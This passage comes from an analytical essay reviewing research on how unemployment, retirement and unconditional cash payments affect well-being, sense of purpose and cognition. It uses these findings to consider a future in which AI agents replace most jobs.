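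Unemployed people scored lower than employed people on all six functions. The gap was largest for status, at 0.94 standard deviations, which puts the average employed person above about 83% of the unemployed. It was 0.73 for finances, 0.59 for time structure, 0.51 for activity, 0.45 for collective purpose and 0.39 for social contact. The status estimate is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 1.42.

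A large gap does little damage if the function hardly affects mental health, so Paul and colleagues calculated a regression weight for each function. The weight for finances is 0.20. If two people score the same on the other five functions but one is a standard deviation better off financially, her mental health should be about 0.2 standard deviations better. The six functions together explained 19% of the variation in mental health. The other 81% reflects errors in the questionnaires and other differences between people, such as illness and family troubles.

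Multiplying each gap by its weight gives a rough idea of how much each loss might contribute to unemployed people's poorer mental health.

| Function | Gap between employed and unemployed (d) | Regression weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.146 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.122 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.089 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.072 |
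| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Total | | | 0.46 |

The total is 0.46 standard deviations, and the five latent functions make up roughly two thirds of it. Direct comparisons of mental health find a similar gap. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier meta-analysis that put it at 0.54.

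The table is only an illustration, because it uses correlations, which cannot establish causes. Lack of money may do more harm than the finances row suggests. A man who can't afford a round of drinks may stop going to the pub, and the calculation would count this as lost social contact even though the cause was money. Mood could also distort the answers, since someone who is depressed for other reasons may feel poor, useless and looked down on. The status row also depends heavily on which questionnaire was used to measure mental health. The correlation was 0.44 on one of the two standard questionnaires but only 0.17 on the other, and Paul and colleagues could not explain the difference.

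Even so, the results don't fully fit Jahoda's account. By 1982 she believed that modern welfare states had largely protected the unemployed from the psychological damage of poverty, but finances had the largest weight of the six factors. Paul and colleagues suggest that the hunger she saw in Marienthal led her to underestimate the effect of merely having much less than other people. Activity, which she thought an employer had to impose on people, had almost no separate effect.

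### Students, homemakers and retirees

If jobs are the main source of the latent functions, other people without jobs, such as students, homemakers and retirees, should lack them too. Paul and colleagues compared each of these groups with employed people, although some of the comparisons rest on few studies. Students scored only slightly lower overall, with a gap of 0.18, mostly because they had less time structure and collective purpose. The gap of 0.25 for homemakers was not statistically significant. Retirees had a gap of 0.70, slightly larger than the 0.61 for unemployed people.

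The results for students and homemakers seem to contradict Jahoda. Paul and colleagues reply that studying resembles employment, because students have timetables, classmates and tasks set by others. They add that many homemakers are probably on parental leave and still think of themselves as nurses or accountants, but they offer no figures on how many had a job waiting. The point about students is more convincing, but it implies that an institution can supply most of the latent functions without paying a wage. It is less clear that students would keep their sense of purpose if there were no job for them afterwards.

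Status follows a different pattern from the other functions. Unemployed people scored 0.94 lower than employed people on status, but students, homemakers and retirees together scored only 0.11 lower. Similarly, in a representative sample of 998 Germans, Paul and Batinic (2009) found that employees, including unskilled manual workers, had more time structure, social contact, purpose and activity than people outside the labour force, but not significantly more status. So people don't seem to need a job to be respected, but they lose respect when they are expected to have one and don't, as the norm account predicts.

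The two-thirds figure may therefore include some harm from stigma, because Jahoda counted status as a latent function and most of the status gap could equally be stigma. Of the 0.46 in the table, finances account for a little under a third, status for about a quarter, and the other four functions, which are harder to explain as stigma, for about two fifths.

The same calculation for retirees gives a much smaller total, even though their overall gap in the latent functions is at least as large as that of the unemployed.

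| Function | Gap between employed and retired (d) | Regression weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social contact | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| Activity | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.029 |
| Collective purpose | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.090 |
| Status | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.021 |
| Time structure | 0 to 0.59 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.089 |
| Finances | about −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.020 |
| Total | | | 0.17 to 0.26 |

Two of the rows are rough. Paul and colleagues report no significant difference in time structure between retirees and either employed or unemployed people, so the table allows for a gap between retirees and employed people anywhere from zero to as large as the gap for unemployed people. The finances figure is calculated from two other comparisons. Retirees were 0.83 better off than unemployed people, who were 0.73 worse off than employed people, so retirees were about 0.10 better off than employed people.

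Retirees have lost a great deal of company and activity, but these functions have the smallest weights. They have kept their incomes and most of their status, which have larger weights. Their loss of purpose is the biggest item in the table and somewhat larger than that of the unemployed. But the weights come from studies of people in many situations, and company may matter more to a widower of 80 than its weight implies.

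### A combined explanation

*The Benefits of Work*, a later meta-analysis of 90 sources and 69,723 people, tested Jahoda's model and the agency restriction model together and found that both were partly right. Employed people had more of all five latent functions and less financial strain, each of which was associated with lower distress and higher life satisfaction. The link between money and life satisfaction was especially strong.

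The paper also found that these benefits could explain the whole difference in psychological distress between employed and unemployed people. Having a job made no further difference to distress once the model included money and the latent functions other than activity. Only purpose, status and financial strain helped to explain the gap in life satisfaction, and part of that gap remained unexplained. These results suggest that an unemployed woman with enough money, a respected position in her village and useful things to do would be about as calm as her employed neighbour but somewhat less satisfied with her life.

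The remaining dissatisfaction might reflect the social norm that adults should have jobs, because a person who believes this may rate her life lower for lacking one, whatever else it contains. It might also come from something the questionnaires missed. Paul and colleagues suggest adding competence to the list, since a study that surveyed people six times found that their sense of competence rose when they found jobs and that this affected their mental health.

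Both meta-analyses found that money and the latent functions matter, but they share some source studies, so neither independently confirms the other. The statistical model in *The Benefits of Work* had as many adjustable parameters as correlations to explain. Such a model always fits perfectly, so its fit is no evidence that unemployment causes the losses and the losses cause distress, rather than the other way round.

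### Whether losing a job causes the harm

Unhappiness might make people more likely to be out of work. A depressed clerk may make mistakes, be among the first laid off when his firm cuts staff, and then interview badly for other jobs. If this happened often, unemployed people would have worse mental health than employed people even if losing a job harmed nobody.

Factory closures partly solve the problem. When a whole plant shuts, cheerful and depressed workers lose their jobs together, so a worker's mood can't be the reason for the dismissal. Marienthal was such a case, but the researchers arrived after the closure and had no earlier measurements of the villagers' mental health. Even after a closure, the cheerful workers may find new jobs sooner, in which case a survey a year later would find mostly the unhappy ones still unemployed.

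Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can compare each person's well-being before and after becoming unemployed. Gedikli and colleagues pooled 29 long-running studies from rich countries and found that unemployed people's well-being was 0.32 standard deviations lower than that of employed people. In the four studies that recorded changes over time, the change in well-being was about 0.25 worse for people who became unemployed than for employed people. The pooled studies include research on plant closures in Germany, but Gedikli and colleagues give no separate result for closures.

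A fall of 0.25 is real harm, but only about half the 0.54 gap in mental health from the earlier meta-analysis. Some of the difference probably existed before people lost their jobs. Some may also develop later, because people out of work for more than a year or two were 0.76 below employed people. That figure drops to 0.53 without two results that Gedikli and colleagues had to estimate less directly, but this is still well above 0.32, so people evidently don't get used to unemployment.

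Gedikli and colleagues also looked for effects in both directions, using studies that had measured employment and well-being twice. People who were unemployed at the first date had lower well-being at the second than their earlier well-being would predict. Low well-being at the first date also made later unemployment more likely, and this effect was the stronger of the two. This part of the analysis used few samples, with different lengths of time between the surveys, so the exact relative size of the two effects is uncertain.

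The result suggests a vicious circle in which unemployment makes people unhappy and unhappiness makes it harder to find work. Comparisons between employed and unemployed people therefore probably overstate how much mass automation would harm mental health, since a company that replaces its whole accounts department with AI agents lays off everyone in it, depressed or not. But those who took the job loss hardest could still get stuck in the circle if they had to compete for the remaining jobs.

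### Whether it hurts less where more people are jobless

Clark found that joblessness in Britain hurts less where it is common, even after he allowed for lasting differences between individuals, such as a gloomy temperament. He also found that the people whose well-being fell most when they became unemployed were less likely to stay unemployed. These findings suggest how joblessness could become entrenched in a town. As more people lose their jobs, being out of work hurts less, so people have less reason to take whatever job they can get.

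This may not apply to a future with few jobs. If the people who mind unemployment most are the quickest to leave it, those who remain will tend to be people who minded it less. Average well-being among the unemployed could then rise even though nobody had become happier. If agents took over most jobs, the people who minded unemployment most would have little chance of leaving it for work.

Evidence from Germany provides weaker support. In *Unemployment as a social norm in Germany*, Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008) found that high regional unemployment lowered the well-being of employed men. It also lowered the well-being of unemployed men, but by significantly less. They found no such difference for women.

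| Average life satisfaction, out of 10 | Region with little unemployment | Region with high unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Employed men | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Unemployed men | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Gap | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The gap narrows by 0.4 points, but both groups are worse off in the second region. The employed men may fear for their own jobs. The unemployed men may feel less ashamed but also have less chance of finding work, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. Higher unemployment might therefore narrow the gap mainly by making employed men less happy.

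Gedikli and colleagues tested the norm account by dividing countries into two groups, using an index of how strongly people in each country expect one another to work. In countries with a weaker norm, including Britain, the United States and France, unemployed people were 0.20 below employed people. In Germany, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland, where the norm is stronger, the gap was practically the same, at 0.22.

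Leaving out one very large study changes the result completely and raises the gap in the strong-norm countries to 1.25, more than six times the gap in the others. Gedikli and colleagues treat this as support for the norm account, but a finding that depends so much on one study is fragile. Results from the six remaining samples also differ widely, and when the researchers used each country's exact score instead of splitting the countries into two groups, they found no significant relationship. They also found no sign that the harm had changed over the years, although they had thought the 2008 financial crisis might have made unemployment seem more normal.

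Evidence about individuals is somewhat better. Gedikli and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which unemployed people who were more committed to work suffered more. In their own data, unemployed men were 0.72 below employed men, while the gap among women was 0.48. A norm that men should provide for their families would explain this. Jahoda's model would too, because many women who lose a job still have housework and children to structure the day, as the women of Marienthal did. Paul and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in how closely Jahoda's functions were linked to mental health. Men may therefore suffer more because they lose more of what a job provides, or because others judge them more harshly, rather than because they need what it provides more than women do.

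### A worse life but not a worse day

Most of these studies ask people to sum up their lives or their recent state of mind. *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2010) instead used the Day Reconstruction Method, in which unemployed and employed people divided a day into episodes and reported what they were doing, how long it took and how they felt. The researchers then calculated how good each person's day had been on average, giving more weight to longer episodes.

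Employed people were more satisfied with their lives than unemployed people and felt better during similar activities. Yet the average quality of the day was the same in both groups. Suppose an employed man spends eight hours at work, which he rates 5 out of 10, and eight hours on meals, television and friends, which he rates 7. His day averages 6. An unemployed man rates those same leisure activities only 6, but he spends all sixteen waking hours on them, so his day also averages 6.

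Knabe and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing aspirations from feelings. People who lose their jobs still want the life they had, so they judge their new one a failure. Their feelings from moment to moment adapt more easily, partly because they can spend their former working hours on things they like more than work.

British data broadly match the German result. *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2021) used a nationally representative survey from 2014 and 2015. Employed people rated work among the least enjoyable parts of their day, and unemployed people spent more time on leisure and other things they enjoyed. The two groups did not clearly differ in how they felt during the same kinds of activity. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, had reported that unemployed people enjoyed most activities less, so the German result on this point is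 less secure. The earlier version also reported that unemployed people were substantially less satisfied with their lives.

These findings count against the Marienthal picture of unemployment, in which empty hours are themselves painful. If the lack of a timetable made each day miserable, diaries should show it. The findings fit the norm account well, because people may feel shame mainly when they have to describe their lives to a neighbour or an interviewer. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hoang and Knabe write that most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days but suffer when they reflect on their lives.

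The diaries are less of a problem for Jahoda's idea of collective purpose, because a man can enjoy a day of watching films and still conclude, correctly, that nothing he did made anyone better off. He could think so without being ashamed or short of money. A measure of how pleasant the day was would miss this loss, as well as any loss of agency. The diaries are also hard to reconcile with the panel studies, which find worse mental health as well as lower life satisfaction. One possible reason is that most unemployed people have tolerable days while a minority become seriously depressed, and averages hide that minority.

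### What would happen if joblessness became ordinary

The calculation from Paul and colleagues' figures can show roughly how much of the harm would remain if governments replaced lost wages and the stigma faded. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that jobless people would have the same small status gap, 0.11, as today's students, homemakers and retirees.

| Situation of people without jobs | Predicted gap in mental health | Share of them below the average worker |
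|---|---|---|
| Unemployed today | 0.46 | 68% |
| Income fully replaced | 0.32 | 63% |
| Income replaced and little stigma | 0.21 | 58% |

On these assumptions, money and respect would remove more than half of the harm, and most of the rest would come from the loss of daily structure and purpose. The last figure falls within the range for retirees, who already have incomes and face little stigma. This agreement is reassuring, but it is to be expected because both calculations use the same weights.

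The weights also come from societies organised around jobs, and they could change in either direction if few people had jobs. Someone without a job today can still plan around other people's working hours, because his friends are free at weekends and his children have school in the week. Without most people working, that shared timetable might disappear and everyone would find it harder to organise a day. But a jobless man who now has nobody to go fishing with on a Tuesday would have company if his neighbours were free too. Jahoda's model predicts some lasting harm, but these uncertainties make it hard to say how much.

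The norm account gives more reason for hope about the long run, but beliefs might change much more slowly than the job market. A 50-year-old who grew up despising idleness could still be ashamed of his own after all his neighbours had stopped working.

In the agency restriction model, the harm from unemployment depends on how much money jobless people have and whether they can rely on it, so the number of jobless people isn't enough to predict it. A payment that covered the rent but that a government could cut at any budget might leave people as unable to plan as the unemployed are now. On this view, a smaller, secure income might do more good than a larger one that ministers could withdraw.

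Supporters of the three models disagree partly because they have made different comparisons. Jahoda began with people who had lost, all at once, everything a job provides. Fryer and others who stressed money compared poorer unemployed people with those who were less poor, and Clark compared people who had many jobless neighbours with people who had fewer. Each comparison can identify a real cause without showing how large the others are. To measure the causes separately, researchers need cases in which only one thing changes, such as when an unemployed person reaches pension age and is no longer expected to work, or when an experiment gives jobs to some people and only money to others.

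## What retirement shows

Retired people lack several of the latent functions of work about as much as unemployed people do, yet they are generally less unhappy. In Germany, people who have just retired from a job rate their lives at 7.2 out of 10 on average, while people close to retirement who have been unemployed for years rate theirs at 6.1. Because the two groups also differ in health, education and income, following the unemployed people into retirement is more informative. When an unemployed man starts drawing a pension, he gains neither a timetable nor colleagues, and the main change is that people no longer expect him to have a job.

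### From unemployment to retirement

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that unemployed people become substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retire. Their data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews about 20,000 people a year. In the 2011 working-paper version, they followed 2,108 people who retired from a job and 696 who retired after at least two years of unemployment. Average life satisfaction did not change for those who had jobs, but for the long-term unemployed it rose from 6.1 to 6.5 in the year they retired and stayed near that level.

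Better health or a higher income could explain some of the rise in life satisfaction, so the researchers adjusted for both. In a summary for VoxEU, they put the remaining rise at about 0.3 points for an average man living with a partner, compared with about 0.2 points for getting married. Among women, only those who had also been unemployed earlier in their lives clearly gained, though the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

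Hetschko and colleagues explain the rise with George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's economic theory of identity. In this theory, well-being depends on people's consumption and leisure and on whether they live up to the rules for their social category. Retiring moves a person into a category with no duty to work, so an unemployed person should gain even if her days stay the same. An employed person lives up to the rules both before and after retiring, so this part of her well-being should not change.

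Schmälzle, Wetzel and Huxhold (2019), in *Pathways to retirement*, extended the test to 6,525 people in the same survey who had reached retirement by one of five routes. The last column shows any jump in the year after retirement beyond the longer trend.

| Situation before retiring | People | Life satisfaction in the year of retiring | Jump in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 4,190 | 7.34 | None detected |
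| Unemployed for up to three years | 768 | 6.65 | 0.23 |
| Unemployed for four years or more | 317 | 6.22 | 0.49 |
| Homemaker or otherwise inactive | 674 | 7.35 | None detected |
| Retired early because of disability | 576 | 5.43 | 0.41 |

The norm account fits this pattern well. The homemakers already had a role that people accepted, and their satisfaction did not jump. People with a shorter spell of unemployment gained about half as much as the long-term unemployed. Many in the shorter-spell group were probably living on unemployment benefit until their pension began, which German policy encouraged, so they may have felt less stigma before they retired. The rise among people with disabilities is harder to interpret, because stopping work may also have improved their health.

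### Security, job hunting and company

A pension also changes a person's finances. The household incomes of the long-term unemployed rose by about 6% when they retired, and the researchers adjusted for the amount of money but not for its security. A means-tested benefit can shrink when a spouse earns more or a government changes the rules, whereas a pension normally lasts for life. On the agency restriction model, this security could explain part of the rise in satisfaction. The homemakers are weak evidence against that, because their satisfaction did not jump even though they could also start drawing pensions. But many of them probably lived mainly on a husband's income.

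The end of job hunting explains part of the rise for some people. Men who had been looking for work shortly before they retired gained nearly 0.7 points instead of 0.3, though the estimate of the difference is imprecise. Men who had not been looking also gained, so the end of job hunting can't be the whole explanation. It is also unlikely that people retired because they were starting to feel better, since German rules obliged many unemployed people to claim a pension as soon as they could. In the study, 57% of the long-term unemployed first reported being retired at 61 or 62.

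Hetschko and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that the broken norm is "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. They reason that retirement doesn't restore a timetable or colleagues, yet unemployed people who retire return to the level of satisfaction they had before they lost their jobs. If they are right, Jahoda's latent functions would matter little to how people judge their lives.

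Their data are less clear than this suggests. They followed 258 people from a job through unemployment into retirement. On average, they rated their lives at 6.31 in their last year of work, 6.25 while unemployed and 6.61 once retired. Unemployment had hardly lowered the average, so there was little to recover from. Perhaps the last year at work was already bad because people could see the redundancies coming. When the researchers compared each person's ratings across all their working years and adjusted for other changes, they did find a fall during unemployment of 0.29 points for men and 0.25 for women.

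People's social lives may also change after they retire, partly because friends of the same age are retiring too. *The impact of retirement on loneliness in Europe* compared people who faced different pension ages. It found no clear effect on loneliness at first, but four to six years later retirement had made people less lonely, and they took part in more group activities. These changes come too late to explain a jump in satisfaction in the first year, but they could help explain why people remain satisfied.

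### Sense of purpose

People might be satisfied with their lives in retirement and still have less sense of purpose. In *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, Best and Hill (2020) surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found that the fully retired reported less purpose than people who were still working, while the partly retired did not differ from the workers. Retirement may not have caused the difference, though. People who have lost their sense of purpose may retire for that reason, and an illness or the death of a spouse could lower someone's sense of purpose and also lead them to stop working.

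*The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) tried to separate the effect of retirement from the effects of whatever led people to retire. It used the age rules of Social Security, the American state pension. People can first claim a reduced pension at 62 and a full one between 65 and 67, depending on when they were born. Many retire at these ages, but there is no reason for illness or bereavement to suddenly become more common at 62. If sense of purpose jumps when people become eligible, retirement is probably the reason.

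Suppose 1,000 people turn 62 and the pension leads 170 of them to retire who otherwise would not have. If average purpose across all 1,000 then rises by 0.05 standard deviations, and nothing has changed for the other 830, the 170 must have gained an average of about 0.3 standard deviations. The actual calculation follows the same logic but also adjusts for ageing and combines the two pension ages. It used data from 8,113 Americans who answered questions about their sense of purpose two or three times between 2006 and 2016.

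| Comparison | Difference in sense of purpose (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Retired people and workers at the same date | −0.21 |
| The same people before and after retiring | −0.08 |
| People who retired because they had reached a pension age | +0.32 |

The first two rows suggest that retirement lowers purpose, but the third suggests that it raises purpose by about 0.3 points on a 1-to-6 scale. The third estimate best accounts for selection, but it is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The gain was 0.37 points in the first four years of retirement and 0.20 in the next four, when it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

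The positive result applies only to people who retired because a pension became available. Compared with the whole sample, those who retired for this reason at 62 were 44% less likely to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, 36% less likely to have a degree and 48% less likely to have above-median earnings. Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from poorer people leaving jobs they disliked. That is plausible, but they worked out only what kind of people retired at 62 and did not measure the gain separately for people leaving good and bad jobs. The people who retired because they reached the later pension age resembled everyone else, except that more of them were women.

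The method also assumes that reaching a pension age affects purpose only by causing people to retire. A woman who stays in her job at 62 may feel freer because she can now afford to leave, and the calculation would wrongly count that improvement as an effect of retirement.

The questionnaire is also limited because it covers goals and whether daily activities seem important, but not being useful to others. A retired bus driver who takes up fishing might have a stronger sense of direction than he had at work and still feel that nobody relies on him. He would then score higher on this scale but have lost what Jahoda called collective purpose, on which retirees score well below employed people. He may not mind the loss. Best, Pfund and colleagues (2021) note in *Older Adults Place Greater Importance on a Purposeful Retirement* that some people think a purpose is not essential in retirement.

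### Memory and physical health

The evidence on mental sharpness is less favourable to retirement. In *Mental Retirement*, Rohwedder and Willis (2010) compared people in their early 60s in the United States, England and other European countries. The Journalist's Resource reports that 65% to 70% of men in the United States, England and Denmark were still working at that age, but only 10% to 20% in France and Italy. People aged 60 to 64 did better on memory tests, as a group, in countries where more of them worked.

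Rohwedder and Willis argue that early retirement causes the lower scores. They reason that pension, tax and disability rules explain most of the difference in retirement rates between countries, and that workers' poor memory doesn't determine those rules. But countries with different pensions also differ in schooling and much else that affects memory, and a comparison of so few countries can't easily separate these influences.

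Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner (2026), in *Does Employment Slow Cognitive Decline?*, compared areas within the United States instead. If the car industry shrinks nationally, a town with many car workers will lose jobs for reasons unrelated to its residents' memory. Using surveys from 1996 to 2018, they found that such losses led to lower cognitive scores, mainly among men aged 51 to 64. The local shocks did not predict women's employment well enough to show whether women were affected in the same way.

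Kouchekinia and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect in a column on the study, *Increasing Employment in Pre-Retirement Years Slows Cognitive Decline*. Men's employment rate falls by 18 percentage points between the ages of 51 and 61. If it fell by only nine points, the average man's score would be a tenth of a standard deviation higher, about as much as he normally loses over those years.

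The effect is surprisingly large. If only the men who kept their jobs benefited, the whole gain would come from nine men in every hundred, and each would have to score about 1.1 standard deviations higher, which is eleven times the normal decline. More likely, the collapse of a local industry harms many people, including men who stay employed, through poverty, stress or worse local services. All of this harm would appear in the estimate as an effect of lost employment.

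Other studies also tend to favour working longer. Hale, Bijlsma and Lorenti analysed data on more than 20,000 Americans and estimated that retiring at 67 or later slowed cognitive decline by 30% to 34%, according to Florida Tech's *Retirement and Cognitive Functioning*. Newswise reports that the benefit appeared regardless of education or occupation. If that is right, even a job that does little for someone's sense of purpose may help keep their mind sharp. However, people who are already sharper tend to work longer, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the researchers adjusted for this.

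European studies that used changes in public pensions found no similar harm to physical health, with effects ranging from neutral to positive, according to *The impact of retirement on health*. Kowatek's *Unique real-world data shows early retirement hastens cognitive decline* describes research in which people who joined a pension programme became healthier in general while their cognition worsened. Plamen Nikolov, one of the lead researchers, thinks that social engagement may matter most for cognition, but this is hard to reconcile with the European finding that retirement eventually makes people less lonely. Kouchekinia and colleagues say that they could not determine which aspects of work protect the mind, so a demanding hobby or a busy club might protect it as well as a job does.

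### Forced exits and bad jobs

An average can hide opposite effects of retirement on different people, such as a cleaner who was eager to retire and a surgeon whose hospital pushed him out. Of the Germans who retired from a job, 31% rated their lives higher than the year before and 31% rated them lower. Some of this is ordinary variation in how people answer from year to year, but an unchanged average doesn't guarantee that any particular person will be as satisfied after retiring as before.

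Hetschko and colleagues studied only retirees who said they did not intend to work again. They warn that if a government made the long-term unemployed retire at a certain age, those who didn't accept retirement might still feel a duty to work. An accountant who loses her job to an AI agent at 55 could likewise receive a generous pension and still think of herself as unemployed.

Being forced out of work may have effects that last into old age. The 2014 paper found no sign that unemployment before retirement had a lasting effect. *Looking back in anger?* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2019) then separated people who had lost their last job against their will from those who had chosen or influenced their unemployment. Those who had lost their job against their will were less satisfied in retirement, by more than their smaller pensions could explain, while the others showed no such effect.

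Clark and Lepinteur (2024), in *I Can't Forget about U*, found a similar pattern among 47,795 retired people over 65 in 29 countries. Those who had ever been unemployed for six months or more scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on a quality-of-life questionnaire that includes how much control people feel they have. Current income, health and family circumstances explained little of the gap, and the rest was about as large as the effect of not living with a partner. The gap roughly doubled, to 0.29, when they used unemployment among people of the same age, sex, education and country to separate the effect of a bad labour market from that of people's own choices.

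The mark was about 44% weaker among people who had been retired for more than five years, but it did not disappear. The norm account can't fully explain this, because if unemployment hurt only while people were breaking a norm, the harm should end once they retire and the norm no longer applies to them. Some people may lose confidence for good, or look back on a career that went wrong.

### Retirees and a 25-year-old who never works

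Retirement shows that a society can exempt millions of able adults from the duty to work without making most of them miserable. A 25-year-old in an economy run mostly by AI agents might be exempt too, and a government could pay her the equivalent of a pension.

Unlike most retirees, a young person who had never worked would not have a career behind her. The retirees in Clark and Lepinteur's study had spent an average of 38 years in the labour market, and the sample excluded anyone with less than a year in it. People often feel they have earned their pensions. It is unclear whether a young person could feel entitled to the same freedom without having worked for it, although she might if nobody else had worked either.

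A young person who depended entirely on a basic income would probably have fewer assets than a retiree, too. About 61% of the Germans who retired from a job owned their home, as did half of those who retired from long-term unemployment. If a government cut its payments, many of these people would still have a place to live. The young person would have no home to fall back on unless she inherited one.

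The gain in purpose is even less likely to carry over, because it is relative to the job people left. A warehouse worker who hated his shifts feels better when they stop, but someone who has never had a bad job can't get that relief. The worker's improvement shows that having no job can be better than having a bad one, but not how either compares with having a good one. The improvement may also be temporary. A 25-year-old could have sixty years ahead of her, but Yemiscigil and colleagues followed people for at most eight years, and Schmälzle and colleagues for ten years after they retired.

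Studies of memory are also a poor guide, because they measure how quickly people over 50 lose abilities they developed earlier, often at work. A young adult still has to develop many of those abilities. If employers no longer trained her, the damage could be greater than anything these studies detect, but a good university or a demanding apprenticeship might prevent it.

The German homemakers are in some ways a closer comparison than people who retired from a job. They had spent more than nine of the previous ten years out of paid work, yet they rated their lives as highly as people who had been employed until they retired. Many had raised children, and nearly all were women in a generation that expected wives to run the household. They didn't face the stigma of unemployment. They also had people who depended on them, and a 25-year-old living alone on a basic income might not.

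## What happens when people get income without work

In several recent experiments, researchers made regular payments, with no work requirement, to people not much older than the 25-year-old on a basic income. They chose the recipients at random, so later differences between recipients and the comparison group probably came from the money. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how extra income affects purpose, time use and mental health, but weaker evidence about life without work, because most recipients who had jobs kept them.

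### The American experiment

From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities in Texas and Illinois paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low or modest incomes. They paid another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman had often said that AI might make some form of basic income necessary. Research grants, some from US government agencies, helped pay for data collection and analysis.

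*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied payments that raised household incomes by about 40%. Recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, a reduction of roughly 5%, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients' average hours were lower mainly because fewer of them had jobs. The share with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower than in the comparison group. If the people who made up that difference would each have worked 40 hours a week, they alone would account for an average reduction of about 1.5 hours.

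*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed the health of the same people. Recipients reported much less stress and distress in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. Life satisfaction and everyday feelings followed the same pattern. People may have got used to the money, or it may have helped most in the first year because of the pandemic. Over the whole experiment, the researchers could rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations, though that average partly hides the early gain because it gives more weight to the later years.

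These averages can't show whether giving up work did any harm. An earlier meta-analysis found that unemployed people's mental health was 0.54 standard deviations worse than employed people's. If the mental health of each of the 39 extra people without jobs worsened by that much, the average across all 1,000 recipients would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little for the experiment to detect. A benefit of the same size would also be too small to detect.

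The experiment also gives little reason to expect that cash will weaken the norm that adults should work. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients came to value work more and to view people who don't work more negatively. In the comparison group, 31% said they had a disability, and the share among recipients was 4.3 percentage points higher. Some recipients may have seen a doctor and received a diagnosis. Vivalt and colleagues also suggest that people without jobs may call themselves disabled to lessen the stigma of not working. Diagnosis seems the more likely explanation, because the difference had faded by the last survey, when the payments were still reducing employment.

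### The German experiment

A German experiment with similar payments had much better results. Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that supports basic income, paid recipients €1,200 a month for three years from 2021, using money from around 140,000 private donors, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. More than two million people registered. The main analysis compares 107 recipients with 1,580 people who received only small sums for completing surveys. Everyone in both groups was aged 21 to 40, lived alone when they joined and had a monthly after-tax income of €1,100 to €2,600.

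*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that the payments improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations, life satisfaction by 0.43 and sense of purpose by 0.25. If purpose scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.25 would move an average person above about 60% of the comparison group. A March 2026 update added a survey from 18 months after the payments ended. Recipients had scored 0.38 higher than the comparison group on a combined index of the three measures during the programme, and they still scored 0.36 higher in the new survey, but their satisfaction with income had largely returned to the comparison group's level.

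The result for purpose is the least secure of the three. It comes from a single question about how meaningful people found their lives. Recipients started 0.13 below the comparison group, and the effect is only weakly significant without adjusting for this difference. About half of the 0.25 comes from a decline in the comparison group, whose members may have been disappointed to miss out. Disappointment can't explain much of the improvement in mental health, because the comparison group's mental health hardly changed.

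Recipients might also have exaggerated their well-being to help the case for basic income. Bohmann and colleagues point out that recipients were no more likely than the comparison group to support such a policy at the end, and that recipients' reports of their employment matched official records. These replies are reasonable, but official records can't confirm how meaningful someone finds her life.

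There is better evidence that recipients gained some agency. They felt more autonomous, by 0.32 standard deviations, though a feeling of control can be mistaken. More concretely, they saved about €450 a month more than the comparison group, and by the end they were 14 percentage points less likely to have under €10,000 in assets. Someone with a year's rent saved can turn down a bad job or retrain. This fits the agency restriction model, in which secure money helps people plan.

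The experiment in *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) doesn't show that money can replace a job, because most recipients had the extra income in addition to everything their jobs provided. About 94% of participants were working at the start. The study found no effect on employment and could rule out a change of more than five percentage points in either direction. Recipients reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, partly because a few moved to part-time jobs.

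### Why the two results differ

The two experiments paid similar amounts for the same length of time to people of the same ages, so the difference in mental health is surprising.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 107 |
| Average household at the start | Three people | One person |
| In work at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Change in employment | −3.9 percentage points | None detected |
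| Change in weekly hours | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Mental health during the payments | Better in the first year only | 0.31 standard deviations better |

Bohmann and colleagues think household size matters most. An American mother with two children might spend her $1,000 on the whole family and have little left for her own plans, whereas a German who lived alone could spend all of it as he liked. He also had health insurance and a stronger welfare state, so he was less likely to need the money for a medical bill. Their explanation is plausible, but the two groups differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference was responsible.

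Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that some Americans lost the latent functions of work when they left their jobs, and that this loss might have offset the benefits of the money. On the calculation above, the loss would have lowered the American average by about 0.02 standard deviations, so it can explain very little of a difference of about 0.3.

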